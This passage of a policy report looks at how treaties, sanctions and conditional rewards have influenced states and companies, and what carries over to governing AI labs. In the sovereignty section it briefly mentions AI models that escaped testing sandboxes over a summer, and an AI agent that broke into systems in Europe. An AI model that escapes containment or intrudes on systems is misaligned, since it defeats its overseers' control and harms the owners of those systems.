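A treaty can also affect companies whose own governments reject it. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some explode only years later, when a civilian touches them. More than 100 countries have joined the 2008 convention that bans these weapons, but the United States has not. Textron, an American manufacturer, continued to make one, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, and sell it abroad.

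The convention affected Textron partly through investors. It prohibits members from helping anyone make cluster munitions, and several governments, including those of Belgium and the Netherlands, passed laws against investing in the manufacturers. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest shareholders, excluded Textron from its investments because of the weapon. Campaigners published lists of the banks that still financed such companies.

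On 30 August 2016 Textron announced that it would stop production, citing falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get approval for exports. Three months earlier the Obama administration had blocked further transfers to Saudi Arabia after reports that the weapons had injured civilians in Yemen. American forces had not bought any for years.

The exclusions alone probably would not have ended production, because Textron had continued it for more than seven years after Norway's exclusion. The loss of customers and export approvals explains the end of production more directly. The convention may have contributed to that loss by reducing the number of possible buyers and damaging the weapon's reputation in Congress. But it did not permanently change American policy. In 2023 the United States sent older cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine.

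Textron also gave up a small product line. A treaty that banned a frontier lab's best model would threaten most of its business, and the lab would fight much harder. The closest equivalent in AI would be a ban on a narrow use, such as one kind of autonomous weapon, which a lab could give up while still selling the same model for other uses. Investors might then have some effect, especially on a publicly traded lab such as Anthropic.

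### The sovereignty objection

American critics object that foreign officials Americans did not elect should not govern American companies. The usual reply is that the EU regulates what companies sell in Europe, and a company that dislikes the rules can stop selling there. The United States also makes foreigners follow its rules, as it did with the June export-control order.

That reply works less well for the Commission's questions about the summer's escapes, since the models were being tested outside Europe and some were not on sale. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 offers some support for this, because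 it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. But the Act also exempts research before a product reaches the market, and a court may have to decide which provision prevails.

The Commission has the better argument where a model damaged systems in Europe. American and European courts have long applied competition law to foreign conduct that has effects at home, and a break-in by an AI agent has a more direct effect than a price-fixing agreement does. The Commission would find it much harder to justify supervising an American test that stayed inside its sandbox.

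### The innovation objection

Smith argues that regulation will deprive Britain of access to the models it needs. The country has no general-purpose developer of its own, and defenders need the newest models as much as attackers do. She gives the example of a flaw that OpenAI's tools revealed in October in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70 per cent of websites use. As evidence that regulation is already causing harm, she cites the finding that 7 per cent of releases came late to Britain or not at all.

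In the same research, delays were less serious for the models that matter most for defence. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on a leading index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the consumer version of Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could build on the model from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached either market late. The researchers suggest that American national-security restrictions may now be a bigger barrier than European regulation.

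Smith's argument is stronger as a warning about laws that might follow. A power to inspect models or hold back a release could cause delays that data-protection law never did, especially if officials lack the staff to act quickly. Britain could reduce the risk by limiting the power to the few most capable models and setting a deadline for the regulator's decision, though some labs may still launch elsewhere first.

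Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, draws a different lesson from the same dependence. He argues in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that foreign governments and companies already hold "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. On that view, avoiding regulation would not secure Britain's access, because no British rule provoked the June shutdown.

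## Statistical studies of conditions imposed across borders

American conditions on nuclear fuel led to a compromise with Japan and a refusal from India. Two disputes are too few to establish which outcome is more common. Political scientists and economists have collected hundreds of cases in which a government or international lender set conditions for another country. Their studies are the best guide to how often conditions work, but the targets are states, so some results don't apply to companies.

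### How often sanctions succeed

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) compiled the best-known record of economic sanctions. The 174 cases run from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador after a coup in 2000. The researchers judged about a third to be successes.

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* scores each sanctions case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender (the country applying the pressure) got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts a result of 9 or more as a success. By this measure, about half of the attempts to win a modest policy change succeeded, a higher rate than for ambitious aims such as removing a government.

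Some of the failures were not serious attempts to change the target's behaviour. An essay in Cato Unbound gives the example of President Reagan's sanctions after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Officials hardly expected the sanctions to change Soviet policy. They may have satisfied an angry public, but that does not count as success on the scale.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined an earlier edition that claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five, a success rate of about 4 per cent. Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* lists most of his reasons. He thought the direct or indirect use of force had decided the outcome in 18 cases and that the target had never made the concession in eight. He excluded another six as trade disputes.

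Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace military force. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, defended counting cases in which sanctions helped alongside other pressure. Pape held to his view in a reply, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

Pape was right to exclude cases decided by force for a comparison with AI labs, since no government is likely to send troops to stop a model release. His exclusion of trade disputes is less helpful, because arguments over market access and product rules are probably the closest equivalent to a dispute with a lab. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), a more recent summary, puts the academic consensus on success rates at about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 per cent for most targeted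 ones.

### Threats that never become sanctions

A count of imposed sanctions can miss the targets that gave in before sanctions were imposed. Suppose a government threatens 100 targets and 60 comply at once. It sanctions the other 40, and eight of them comply later. The success rate is 68 per cent if researchers count every threat, but 20 per cent (eight of 40) if they count only the imposed sanctions.

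The difference arises because the 40 sanctioned targets were the ones most likely to resist, since they could best withstand the sanctions or cared most about what they were doing. Statisticians call this a selection problem because whatever puts a case into the sample also affects its outcome.

The 68 per cent does not measure influence either, because it includes any targets that would have changed course without a threat. If 50 of the 100 targets would have done so, the government made the difference in only 18 cases. The number who would have changed course anyway cannot be found by counting outcomes.

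*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset that includes threats of sanctions. In 567 of its 1,412 cases, the sender never imposed the sanctions. Researchers searched news archives for terms such as "embargo" and "aid cuts", wrote a summary of each case and had coders judge the result. They could establish the final outcome in 1,024 cases.

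| What counts as success | Number of successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, partly or fully | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gives in, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The sender achieves more of its goals than the target does | 454 | 32% | 44% |

The success rate ranges from 27 to 56 per cent, depending on how researchers treat settlements and missing outcomes. Even the lowest rate is far above Pape's, partly because nearly half the TIES cases are the kind of trade dispute he excluded.

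If settlements count as successes, senders succeeded in 576 cases, including 262 in which they had not yet imposed sanctions. But selection makes less difference here than in the invented example. Senders succeeded in about 37 per cent of the 845 cases in which they imposed sanctions, compared with 41 per cent of all cases.

The gap may be small because TIES relies on published reports. If an official makes a threat in private and the target quietly complies, the case never enters the data. This is a serious weakness for anyone studying labs. The White House's request to limit GPT-5.6 became public, but other requests may not have.

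TIES also gives some support for governments acting together. Among cases with a known outcome, targets gave in to 51 per cent of joint efforts and 31 per cent of efforts by a single country. But governments may find it easier to agree on demands that the target was already likely to grant, so cooperation may not explain the whole difference. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid, cites an analysis of TIES in which threats of severe costs worked far better than milder threats.

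### Nuclear programmes that never began

Some American laws threaten sanctions against any country that does certain things, such as developing nuclear weapons. Morgan and colleagues left out the countries that obeyed these laws. Most of them presumably never intended to break them, so counting them all as successes would greatly exaggerate the effect of threats. But leaving them all out also omits any country that wanted a bomb and decided against it because of the threatened sanctions.

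Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for those hidden cases. He used data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 to study whether a state began to pursue nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s, Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law. Miller argues that this deterred states with strong economic and security ties to the United States from then on. The states that still started programmes were isolated and had little to lose, so the sanctions that followed usually failed. On this account, imposed sanctions have a low success rate partly because the threat had already deterred other states.

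Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so between 1980 and 2014, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller adds that a threat could also stop an existing programme when the country depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions, as his studies of Pakistan and Taiwan illustrate. In the bargaining model, such a country learns that *p*, the chance that the other side carries out its threat, is higher than it thought.

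The main difficulty is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in the same period, in 1970, and exporters tightened their controls after India's test in 1974. Those changes could explain much of the general decline, but they explain less well why dependent states in particular held back. Many of those states were also American allies with less need for a bomb of their own, but they had been allies before the sanctions laws too. Miller's explanation is therefore plausible, though the timing alone can't separate the effect of threatened sanctions from that of Washington's other efforts to discourage its allies.

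Miller later developed the argument in a book, which largely persuaded reviewers in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence". Another contributor asked whether the policy could survive party polarisation, since President Trump had abandoned his predecessor's nuclear deal with Iran. A target has less reason to comply if the next president may impose the penalty anyway. Miller (2019) recommends that governments give prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once a country has kept its side of a bargain.

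### Reform in return for World Bank loans

In the 1980s the World Bank began lending on condition that governments reformed their economies, for example by opening up trade or selling state companies. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) examines 220 of these programmes. It uses the verdicts of the Bank's own evaluation department, which judged that 36 per cent had failed. The department assessed whether a country had achieved the broader aim of the reform, not whether it had met each condition.

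The successful and failed loans were of similar size and had an average of 45 and 44 conditions respectively. The borrowers differed more. Elected governments received half of the successful loans but only a third of the failed ones, and the countries where loans failed had nearly three times as many government crises. Dollar and Svensson estimated that a newly elected government had a 95 per cent chance of success, compared with about 65 per cent for an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years. Using political factors alone, they could correctly classify 75 per cent of the programmes, a modest improvement on the 64 per cent they would have got right by guessing that every programme would succeed.

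World Bank staff spent about 50 per cent more time supervising the loans that failed. They work harder on a loan in trouble, so this doesn't show that supervision caused the failures. To separate cause from effect, Dollar and Svensson used characteristics such as a country's region and population, which influenced how much effort the Bank made but, they argued, did not directly influence reform. They then found that the effort put into preparing or supervising a loan had no effect on reform. They concluded that lenders should look for governments that already want to reform, because lenders cannot make a government want to.

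The correction also made the estimates roughly three times less precise, so a useful effect is still possible. More importantly, every programme in the sample had a loan, so the study can't show whether countries would have reformed without the money, as Dollar and Svensson acknowledge.

The World Bank's experience is also a poor test of conditions that the lender enforces, and may be better evidence about empty threats than about conditions in general. The Bank paid out almost all its loans in full, even when borrowers had not met the conditions, because managers were under pressure to spend their budgets. Borrowers could reasonably expect the next loan as well. *What did structural adjustment adjust?* (Easterly, 2005) found that none of the 20 countries that borrowed most often between 1980 and 1999 managed both reasonable growth and sound policies throughout.

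### The offer of EU membership

The European Union had a bigger reward to offer and was more willing to withhold it. In *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood*, Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2007) followed 36 countries in eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean from 1988. For each year, they classified what the EU was offering each country, from nothing to membership, and how credible the EU's threats and promises were. They then checked how democratic the country was four years later, using a seven-point scale of political rights.

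In a simple comparison that allowed for income, trade and democratic neighbours, countries with a credible offer of EU membership scored about three points higher than countries with no significant offer. Smaller rewards had less consistent effects. Association agreements, which gave access to the European market, seemed to help only when the EU attached strict political conditions and the country could expect to join eventually.

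The EU chose which countries to offer membership, and candidates such as Poland and Hungary were already becoming democracies and might have continued without the offer. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz partly addressed this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, which reduced the estimated effect of a credible membership offer from about three points to 1.2. The smaller estimate is more believable and still considerable. The effect also remained when they excluded countries that were already free.

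*Coming Together or Drifting Apart?* (Börzel and Schimmelfennig, 2016) likewise found a robust effect from accession conditions and no systematic effect where the EU did not offer membership. It also found that the EU's political influence weakened once a country had joined, as bargaining theory predicts when a government has already handed over its reward.

### What carries over to AI labs

Credible threats and promises probably matter as much for influencing companies as for influencing states. World Bank borrowers got their money whether or not they reformed, while EU applicants could see that the union was prepared to leave them out. A partner state that keeps renewing a lab's contract after the lab breaks its promises is acting like the Bank. The state must also be believed when it promises a reward, such as faster access to public customers for a lab that submits to testing.

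The effect of dependence should carry over to labs too, since a company can compare its alternatives at least as carefully as a government can. But few partner states supply anything a lab would miss as much as a small ally would miss American protection, and none can offer a reward comparable to EU membership.

The equivalent of domestic support is support inside the lab. A condition is more likely to succeed if the lab's leaders, safety researchers or board already want something similar and can use the government's request to win an internal argument. Dollar and Svensson's advice to find reformers would then mean working with the most willing labs. But those labs need the least persuading, and a government that works only with them may do little about the most dangerous releases.

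The success rates themselves should not be applied to labs. A company, unlike a state, can leave a country whose conditions it dislikes, and its home government can forbid it to comply. The timescales also differ. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz allowed four years for an incentive to work, and about half of the TIES cases with a known end date lasted more than a year. A lab may release several models in that time. The few leading labs also watch how governments treat their rivals, so their decisions are not the independent cases that these statistical methods usually assume.

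The Centre for the Governance of AI's study of delayed releases in the EU and Britain has the closest thing to a large sample of labs under government pressure. The study measured whether products arrived late, but not whether they became safer. Its data also have a selection problem, because a lab that changed a product early enough to launch on time would appear unaffected.

A better dataset would start with government requests, including those that labs granted quietly. UK AISI and CAISI could start one by recording each recommendation, what the lab had planned before receiving it, and what the lab then did. They could publish the totals after a delay without naming the companies. Researchers would still have to estimate what each lab would have done without the recommendation, but they would no longer be limited to public disputes.
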